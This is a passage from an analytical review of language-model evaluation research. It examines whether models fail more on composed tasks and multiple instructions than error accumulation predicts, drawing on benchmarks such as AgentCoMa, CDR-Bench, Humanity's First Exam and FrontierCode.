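The numbers may distract the model from the common-sense step. To test this, Alazraki and colleagues put the numbers back into the common-sense questions, where they are irrelevant. Across the 16 models they examined most closely, average accuracy on this step fell from 88% to 81%. The drop was largest for small models. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.1% to 62.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only about two points.

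If we use these lower scores for the common-sense step, the independence prediction averages 73% across the 16 models, but the models solved 51% of the full problems. Irrelevant numbers therefore explain part of the gap, and much of it for some small models, but about 22 points remain.

The separate questions also give the model help that the full problem doesn't. Another problem asks how many square metres of floor you mop when you clean a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom, mopping "where possible". The common-sense version asks directly which floors can be mopped. In the full problem, the model must notice that it has to make this choice before it multiplies length by width, and neither separate question tests this third step.

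Prompting models to break the problem up helped only a little on average, which suggests that noticing the need to do so is not the main difficulty. The researchers used self-ask, a style of prompt in which the model writes its own follow-up questions and answers them one at a time. The average gap shrank only from 29 points to 27. Some models gained more, including Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 33.3% to 44.4%.

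Llama 3.3 70B failed in a different way on a problem about a fitness app that awards a medal for each sports event with at least 20 active athletes. The user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two football matches, played basketball four times and run the London marathon once. Asked only which events qualify, the model correctly ruled out basketball, since two teams of five make ten players. In the full problem, it again checked whether basketball qualified and noted the same team sizes, but then assumed that there were "multiple matches per session". It counted all four basketball games and awarded seven medals instead of three.

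### Is the mixture to blame?

The same 16 models showed almost no gap on two older benchmarks that each combine two steps of the same kind. Bamboogle combines two facts, as in a question about the capital of Africa's second-largest country. The models answered both parts correctly in 53% of cases when asked separately, and the full question in 52%. On MultiArith, which combines two calculations, the average gap was under one percentage point.

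Bamboogle comes from Press and colleagues, who had found a compositionality gap in GPT-3. That gap is almost absent here, which suggests that models can learn to combine familiar kinds of steps.

Alazraki and colleagues argue that models do badly on mixed problems because they have seen few of them in training. They measured how well the models could predict each version of a question, focusing on its least predictable words. The mixed problems were less predictable than either question alone, which suggests that such text was rarer in the training data.

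This evidence is only indirect, and the wording of the questions could produce the same result. The arithmetic version of the garage problem mentions the drill, the cords and the leaf blower twice, and repeated words are easier to predict. The common-sense version leaves out the numbers, which are hard to predict. A better test would be to train a model on mixed problems and see whether the gap closes.

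The researchers also looked for the neurons (small units inside the model) that contributed most to the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the full problems overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step but by only 3% with those for the common-sense step. In GeneralReasoner 4B, the figures were 54% and 10%. This fits the idea that the models treat a mixed problem as an arithmetic problem. But the full problem and the arithmetic version have the same numerical answer, while the common-sense version has an answer in words, so the kind of answer may explain some of the difference in overlap.

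The order of the steps doesn't seem to matter much. In a small test of 30 problems with the arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 8B got 76.7% and 70.0% on the separate steps and 36.7% on the full problems. If errors on the two steps were independent, it would be expected to get 54% on the full problems.

### Unrelated questions in one prompt

AgentCoMa's steps depend on each other, so a model can fail by not carrying the first result forward. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting unrelated questions into one prompt. (This is a different team from the two Li teams mentioned earlier.) The model answers all the questions in order, and the researchers mark each answer separately.

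For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all three separate attempts. They then reran those questions, both alone and in groups of 3, 6, 10 or 20. Rerunning the questions alone shows how many the model would have missed even without grouping.

The score is the share of individual answers that are right, so error accumulation can't lower it. Suppose a model answers 98% of these questions correctly when they come one at a time. If putting them in groups of ten had no effect, it would still get 98% of the individual answers right, though it would get all ten right in only about 82% of groups. If its score falls to 91%, something about the grouping has made the questions harder for the model.

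Claude Opus 5's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten questions at once. All the open-weight models tested also lost accuracy on this benchmark, and those trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost the most.

The loss is smaller when we include questions that the model doesn't reliably answer alone. The next table uses all GPQA-Diamond questions, in groups of six. Token counts show the average output per question, including reasoning.

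| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in sixes | Tokens alone | Tokens in sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.1 | 23.6 | 6,686 | 1,305 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.7 | 32.1 | 7,424 | 1,771 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5 | 51.8 | 4,597 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2 | 79.2 | 4,303 | 2,740 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 689 | 564 |

Claude lost only 0.9 points here. The groups were smaller than in the first test, and this score also counts gains. The SustainScore experiments leave gains out because they test only questions the model has already solved. The 7-point figure would therefore greatly overstate the loss for someone who sends Claude six ordinary science questions together.

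R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 23.6% in groups, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It probably skipped some questions or gave answers that the program couldn't read, since its reasoning often didn't mention every question. Across all the models, only 2.3% of responses on this benchmark were unreadable.

### Less reasoning for each question

Grouping did no harm on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. One covers simple facts, such as a country's capital or a chemical symbol. The other, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions that take a few steps of common sense. In groups of six, average accuracy rose by about two points on each set.

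The average for the factual questions leaves out one model, a Qwen3 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 81.5% to 28.6%. When it had several questions, it often failed to give its answers in the requested form, so the program couldn't read them. This instruction-following failure came from adding questions, with almost no change to the formatting rule.

Li and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they had a limited budget for reasoning, even when the prompt sets no limit. To measure it, they gave each question a tag such as Q01 and told the model to write the tag whenever it turned to that question. They could then count the reasoning tokens for each one. In the seven open-weight models, the count fell roughly as a power law:

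$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

Here $T(k)$ is the number of reasoning tokens that a question gets in a group of $k$, and $m$ is a negative exponent that varies by model and benchmark, with a median of −0.54. At the median, each question in a group of ten gets $10^{-0.54} \approx 0.29$, or about 29%, of the reasoning it would get alone. The total still grows, to about 2.9 times the reasoning for one question.

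Grouping questions cut the reasoning on each by about the same proportion, whether they needed a lot of reasoning or a little. At the median exponent, a question that gets 5,000 tokens of reasoning when asked alone gets about 1,440 in a group of ten, and one that gets 500 gets about 144. The researchers think the model can usually still answer the 500-token question correctly because it was checking more than it needed to, but that the 5,000-token question needs the reasoning it loses. Consistent with this, accuracy fell most on the questions that had taken the most reasoning when asked alone.

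This pattern doesn't prove that shorter reasoning causes the errors, because hard questions take more reasoning and may also be easier to disrupt for other reasons. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the model one question at a time and cut off its reasoning at the length it had used in a group. Accuracy again fell most on the long questions. The drop was larger than in the groups, probably because a model does worse when its reasoning is cut off than when it plans a shorter argument.

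These results make the explanation plausible for the open-weight models. It is less certain for Claude, because the researchers could measure only its total output. In groups of six, Claude's output per question fell by 18%, compared with an average of 61% for all eight models tested. Qwen3.8 27B also cut its reasoning much less than most models. Its median exponent was −0.15, so each question in a group of ten would get about 71% of its usual reasoning. Claude and Qwen3.8 27B both lost relatively little accuracy.

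Training affects how much accuracy a model loses when it shortens its reasoning. Li and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from three stages of training. All three shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final version, trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more robust to shorter reasoning, although the experiments on MathIF linked it to worse instruction following.

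Each model also tended to fail the same questions across different group sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 after correcting for noise. Between different models, the correlation was only 0.24. The researchers used this pattern to put vulnerable questions in small groups and robust ones in large groups. Averaged over seven of the eight benchmarks, this used 43% fewer tokens than asking every question separately, with no loss of accuracy. On the eighth, a set of competition problems, almost every question had to be asked separately.

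A reasoning budget probably doesn't explain the main result of AgentCoMa. Its steps need about as little reasoning as StrategyQA's questions, which models could answer in groups without doing worse. But some reasoning models might have run out of space on AgentCoMa, because Alazraki and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens per response. The 8B DeepSeek model, which scored 34.4% on the full problems, averaged 2,377 tokens on single GSM8K problems in Li and colleagues' tests.

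### Three to five operations at once

*CDR-Bench* (2026) appears to show an equally serious failure. It tests whether models can clean up data by following a list of operations, such as removing email addresses, then web links, then discarding the text if fewer than 100 words remain. In an extra set of tasks based on human annotations, ten models succeeded at 58.8% of single operations but only 30.8% of tasks that combined operations.

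However, a composed task contains at least two operations. If each operation succeeded independently 58.8% of the time, two would both succeed 35% of the time, three 20%, and five only 7%. A composed score of 30.8% is therefore unremarkable, since it is slightly below the expected rate for two operations and above the rate for three or more.

The number of operations varies by task. Safety tagging has three: labeling a user's request as safe or unsafe, labeling the reply the same way, and listing the kinds of harm involved. In rubric scoring, the model rates a response from 0 to 4 on five qualities and must match the human rating on all five. The table compares the composed scores with independence predictions. Each prediction is the product of a model's success rates on the separate operations, averaged over the ten models, except for privacy redaction, where the number of operations varies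 from text to text.

| Task | Operations | Single operation | Composed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details | 2–5 | 71.6 | 42.4 | 51 for two, 37 for three |
| Safety tagging | 3 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 41 |
| Finding and correcting false statements | 4 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 1 |
| Rubric scoring | 5 | 55.2 | 4.1 | 5 |

All ten models did better than predicted on safety tagging. They did much better than predicted on false statements, because the four operations are closely related. A model that recognises that a text has no errors can report zero errors, leave the lists empty and copy the text unchanged. Some models did better on the whole task than on one of its parts. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly picked out the false passages in 12.3% of cases when that was its only task, but completed the full task, which includes picking them out, in 24.7%.

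Rubric scoring is the only one of the four that shows even weak signs of interference. Qwen3.6-35B matched all five ratings in 2.0% of cases, compared with the 9.7% predicted from its rates on the separate ratings. Four other models also fell short of their predicted rates, and the other five slightly exceeded theirs. But *CDR-Bench* counts a task as solved if any of three prompt wordings succeeds. Like allowing repeated attempts, this makes the separate parts look easier than the whole, which could explain some or all of the shortfall.

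Error accumulation also more than accounts for the drop in success on the main benchmark, which has 3,462 tasks and uses fixed programs to produce the correct outputs. GPT-5.4 succeeded at 30.3% of the single editing operations and 22.7% of the composed tasks whose order didn't matter. At the 30.3% rate, two independent operations would both succeed only 9% of the time. That prediction is too low, probably because the texts vary a lot in difficulty.

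The benchmark paper puts more weight on the order of operations. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.0% of cases when a test for discarding the text came before the edits, and in 15.0% when the same kind of test came after all the edits. But a text that fails an early test needs no editing, so the model only has to reject it and copy it out. The later test comes with much more work, so part of the drop would occur even if the model understood the order perfectly. These scores also come from models with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised Qwen3.6-35B's score on this kind of task by almost 20 points.

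### Many instructions, or a chain of them

Compliance falls steadily as a prompt gains more instructions, an effect sometimes called the "curse of instructions". *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured it by giving each of 216 requests from IFEval between one and ten compatible constraints. The request stays the same as constraints are added, whereas in IFEval itself the prompts with more constraints also contain different requests, which could affect compliance.

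In all ten models tested, the share of responses that met every constraint fell sharply as constraints were added, while the success rate for individual constraints fell much less. In a comparison of grading methods, 57.4% of responses met all five constraints and 21.3% met all ten. If we treat the constraints as independent, the five-constraint result implies a success rate of about 90% for each. At that rate, 33% of responses would have met all ten constraints. A fall to about 86% for each constraint explains the lower figure of 21.3%. Most of the drop therefore comes from having more constraints to meet, and perhaps a little comes from constraints interfering with each other.

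Harada and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model that predicts full compliance from the number of constraints alone. It used data from prompts with up to nine constraints to predict the results for ten, with an average error of 3 percentage points. Full compliance evidently falls smoothly as constraints are added, but accumulation and gradually increasing interference could both produce this pattern.

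Their second benchmark gives better evidence on whether instructions harm the underlying task. It attaches up to six style rules to Python problems, such as a maximum line length and a description inside each function. As the number of rules grew, models followed all of them less often, but the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable. So these rules did little or no harm to the models' programming, unlike some of the keyword and length constraints in the SustainScore experiments.

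*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on sequences of instructions that depend on one another. For example, a model might have to change a password and then carry out only those later commands that use the new one. The sequences have two to six steps, and the researchers judge each sequence by its last answer. GPT-4 succeeded on 91.5% of the mathematics sequences, 77.0% of the security ones, 42.5% of the text-editing ones, and 37.5% of those that alternate between answering questions about a text and revising it.

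Accuracy fell with each step, which Chen and colleagues expected because an early mistake carries into later steps. They didn't test the later steps with the correct earlier results supplied, so we can't tell from their figures whether a longer sequence also lowers accuracy for other reasons.

Scoring only the final answer also passes some sequences with earlier mistakes. Llama 3 70B got the right final answer in 18% of the text-editing tasks, which have at least three steps each. If it had followed every step in that 18%, it would have averaged at least 0.54 steps before its first error across all the tasks, but the reported average is 0.40.

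### Which drops need another explanation?

*AgentCoMa* and the experiments with grouped questions give the clearest evidence of failures beyond error accumulation. In *AgentCoMa*, about 22 points of the average drop remain after accounting for the separate error rates and the distraction of extra numbers. In the grouped-question experiments, error accumulation can't lower the measured accuracy. Harada and colleagues' results leave much less to explain, and the drops in *CDR-Bench* and SIFo can be explained without interference.

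A model can therefore fail to combine things it can do separately even when there is no formatting rule. This makes the results of benchmarks like KCIF harder to interpret. If a model answers fewer questions correctly when it must also print the answer in capitals, an evaluator could replace that instruction with a small extra question of similar difficulty. If accuracy falls just as much, the extra work probably caused the drop, rather than the formatting rule.

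## Do the strongest models still show these failures?

Some of the newer models in the experiments above still did worse when a task had more than one part. Claude Opus 5 lost some accuracy when it answered several science questions at once, and GPT-5.2 was generally less accurate when the *SciMIF* questions had added constraints. Even newer models, GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, seldom get an easy question wrong, but most of them can't be relied on to get it right every time. In an October 2026 test of realistic programming work, the best model earned less than half the available marks.

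### Sixteen right answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts meant to be easy for people, unlike those in Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons.

The researchers began with embarrassing mistakes by models that people had shared on social media. They built a pilot set of 500 prompts, found that its broad categories often mixed several skills in one prompt, and divided them into 23 narrower skills. They then wrote new prompts, each of which had to meet three requirements:

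- It tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- It is easy to explain and needs no expertise, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

The scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the second requirement excluded every question that all five models always got right. GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 were not among the five, so their wrong answers did not affect which questions the researchers chose.

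People also make mistakes on these prompts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original prompt correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8%. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, so they were probably more accurate than the average rater.

Each of the 136 original prompts has three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. An original and its variants form a family. The main score, family pass⁴, is the share of families in which the model answers all four prompts correctly in each of four attempts, so one wrong answer out of 16 fails the family.

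The researchers ran each prompt six times, so they presumably averaged over every set of four attempts. If a model answered a prompt correctly five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 sets would exclude the wrong answer, and the prompt would count as one third of a success.

The top five models averaged 85.8% on this score. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of about four or five points, so small differences in rank mean little.

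When models needed only one success in several attempts, the top five all scored 100%. They evidently have the skills the exam tests but don't apply them every time.

### What independent errors would give

Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in

$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

or about 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%. Error accumulation therefore more than explains the drop from 97.8%, and interference couldn't have contributed, because the model answered each prompt separately.

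The actual score is higher because the errors cluster in certain families. Astra's two scores would fit a model that makes no errors on about 92% of families and gets 71% of answers right on the other ten or so. Other patterns would also fit, but all of them would require considerable clustering.

A single-try score counts these errors but understates the weakness. Astra got only one answer in 45 wrong, but it was unreliable on about one question family in 13. If an evaluator asked a question from one of those families only once, the model would probably get it right.

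Clustering also matters for longer jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If steps failed independently, a task would fail more than half the time once it reached 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 steps at 98%. But in the pattern that fits Astra, a job of 35 steps from its strong families would always succeed, and including one step from a weak family would make it fail 29% of the time. A user would need to know which steps are weak, which the average doesn't show.

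### Constraints and symbols

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include an image. Even so, the figures imply that models were at least twice as likely to fail a prompt with an image as one without.

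Two of the exam's text-only categories are closest to the tasks in KCIF and IFEval. The 13 families in "Constraint Satisfaction" test strict formatting instructions or prohibitions that go against what the model would naturally write. The eight families in "Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution" require the model to manipulate symbols by rule and ignore their meaning. KCIF's instructions to reverse an answer or change its case require much the same skill.

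The overall scores limit how badly a model could have done on these 84 prompts. If the 73% share holds for Astra, its other mistakes make up only about 0.6% of all its answers. Even if all of those mistakes fell on the 84 prompts, Astra would still have answered about 96% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Its consistency score on these families could be considerably lower, because one wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail a family.

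So Astra can probably follow a simple constraint or a symbol rule without much difficulty when that is its only task. GPT-4o's results on KCIF were consistent with a success rate of only about 60% on the string instructions alone. The prompts differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress precisely, but a newer model could well lose much less on KCIF just because it makes fewer character errors.

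Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. A benefit seems plausible for symbol manipulation, where a model can work through a word letter by letter. It is less certain for constraints, since Senthil Kumar found that thinking made Qwen3 models worse at following constraints that a small slip would break.

### Failures on one skill at a time

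The researchers limited each prompt to one skill so that a failure would show what the model is bad at. The exam still found failures, which matters for the case against separate testing. A strong model can pass a single-skill benchmark and still be unreliable at one of the skills, because it answers each question only once. Combining skills in one prompt would reveal some of this unreliability, but so would repeating the original question.

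However, some of the prompts are less simple than the researchers' rule suggests. To answer the neon-sign question, a model must read the words, find the third letter of each, name its colour, keep the colours in order and separate them with semicolons. The exam classifies this as colour identification, but an evaluator could test most of those steps separately. If a model fails, we can't tell whether it misread a colour or picked the wrong letter. An easy check would be to point to each letter and ask only for its colour.

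The single-try scores also provide a baseline for a test of combined tasks. If a model got each of two skills right 97.8% of the time, independently, it would succeed at both about 96% of the time. A joint success rate of 95% would be close to that baseline, but a rate of 85% would need another explanation.

Keeping only solved questions, which made the SustainScore results hard to interpret, is also less of a problem with strong models. Suppose an evaluator kept only the exam prompts that Astra had answered correctly once and reran them unchanged. Astra should fail no more than about 2.2% of them, since prompts it has already solved are, if anything, easier for it than average. If it failed 10% after the evaluator added constraints, chance could explain only a small part of the loss. The evaluator would still need a paraphrase control to rule out an effect of the new wording.

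Google has published only 112 of this exam's 544 prompts, so developers would find it hard to train for it the way many apparently trained for IFEval.

### Accuracy and compliance in the same responses

*Humanity's First Exam* mostly tests one thing at a time, so it can't show whether accuracy and compliance go together in ordinary work. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) measured both on the same responses. Its 600 queries came from an internal benchmark at Yellow.ai, the customer-service chatbot company where the three researchers work. Each prompt contained a query, passages from relevant documents, and detailed instructions for a role such as IT support agent. The instructions covered the format, tone and permitted subjects of the reply.

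Another model counted the instructions each response broke and labelled the response as correct, containing unsupported information, or declining to answer for lack of information. The table shows seven of the 13 results.

| Model | Violations | Violations per query | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 1.1 | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 700 | 1.2 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.2 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.3 | 87% |
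| o4-mini | 812 | 1.4 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.2 | 76% |

The two larger GPT-5 models had the fewest violations and the highest accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues say the GPT-5 results challenge their earlier view that instruction following and accuracy are largely independent. They now suggest that a sufficiently advanced reasoning model can do well at both.

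But their table shows that violations and accuracy were already related in the other models. Across all 13 results, the correlation is −0.72, so models that broke fewer instructions tended to be more accurate. Without the three GPT-5 models, the correlation is still −0.60, although ten results are too few to measure it well. Some models are clear exceptions. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, matched Claude Sonnet 4 on accuracy but broke nearly 50% more instructions.

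The labels may also have created part of this link. The paper defines a correct response as one that is accurate and follows every instruction. If the grading model had applied that rule, only the 72 GPT-5 responses (12%) not labelled correct could have contained violations, and each would have had to break about nine instructions to reach 660. More likely, the grading model labelled many responses correct even though they broke an instruction.

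So the 88% is probably close to a score for content alone, and a company can't use it to work out what share of replies it could send to a customer unchanged. That share could be much lower, since GPT-5 averaged more than one violation per query. The data needed to calculate it should exist, because the same grader judged both content and violations for every response.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses and was also one of the models tested. Tripathi and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human graders in a preliminary trial. If Claude favoured its own responses, the scores would understate GPT-5's lead over it. The same possible bias makes the comparison between Claude and GPT-4.1 less reliable.

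Reasoning does not always harm instruction following. Turning on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its violations from 1,202 to 1,094 and raised its accuracy from 81% to 82%. But the paper's claim that thinking models consistently did better than the others is too strong, because DeepSeek-R1 had 1,061 violations, far more than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which used a thinking mode.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

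Programmers on open-source projects often send proposed changes to a maintainer, who decides whether to merge them. A change can work as intended and still be unacceptable, perhaps because it breaks something else or ignores the project's conventions. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether a model's changes would be good enough to merge.

In the original version, more than 20 experienced maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. They wrote grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the criteria as covering correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, clean style and the project's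 conventions, alongside tests that the model doesn't see.

This benchmark grades content and form together. Cognition says it wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), introduced in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and its criteria for correctness and design are stricter.

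| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 |

Opus 5.5 lost only 9.1 points on the harder version. SWE-2 lost 26.1 and went from third place among these six models to last.

These scores don't show which ability failed. Opus 5.5 could have scored 45.5% by clearing every blocker on half the tasks and earning 91% of the marks on those, or by clearing every blocker on 70% of the tasks and earning 65% of the marks on those. A developer would respond differently in the two cases. The zeros are also ambiguous, because a program that gives wrong results and one that works but breaks an essential convention both score zero.

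Accumulated errors could explain many of the zeros. If a task had ten blockers and a model met each one 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only 60% of the time. With 15 blockers, it would meet them all 46% of the time. Larger tasks probably give a model more chances to fail, so the drop between the two versions isn't evidence that correctness and style interfere with each other. In Harada and colleagues' much smaller Python problems, adding style rules hardly affected whether the programs worked.

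FrontierCode also differs from most tests of instruction following because some of its requirements don't appear in the prompt. Cognition says that models struggle to follow unstated constraints, such as habits a programmer would pick up from the surrounding code. A model might follow a naming rule when the prompt states it, but break it here because it didn't infer the rule from the code. An evaluator could separate failures to infer a rule from failures to follow it by rerunning the tasks with the project's conventions written into the prompt. Scoring correctness and conventions separately in both runs would also show whether the added instructions made the code less correct.
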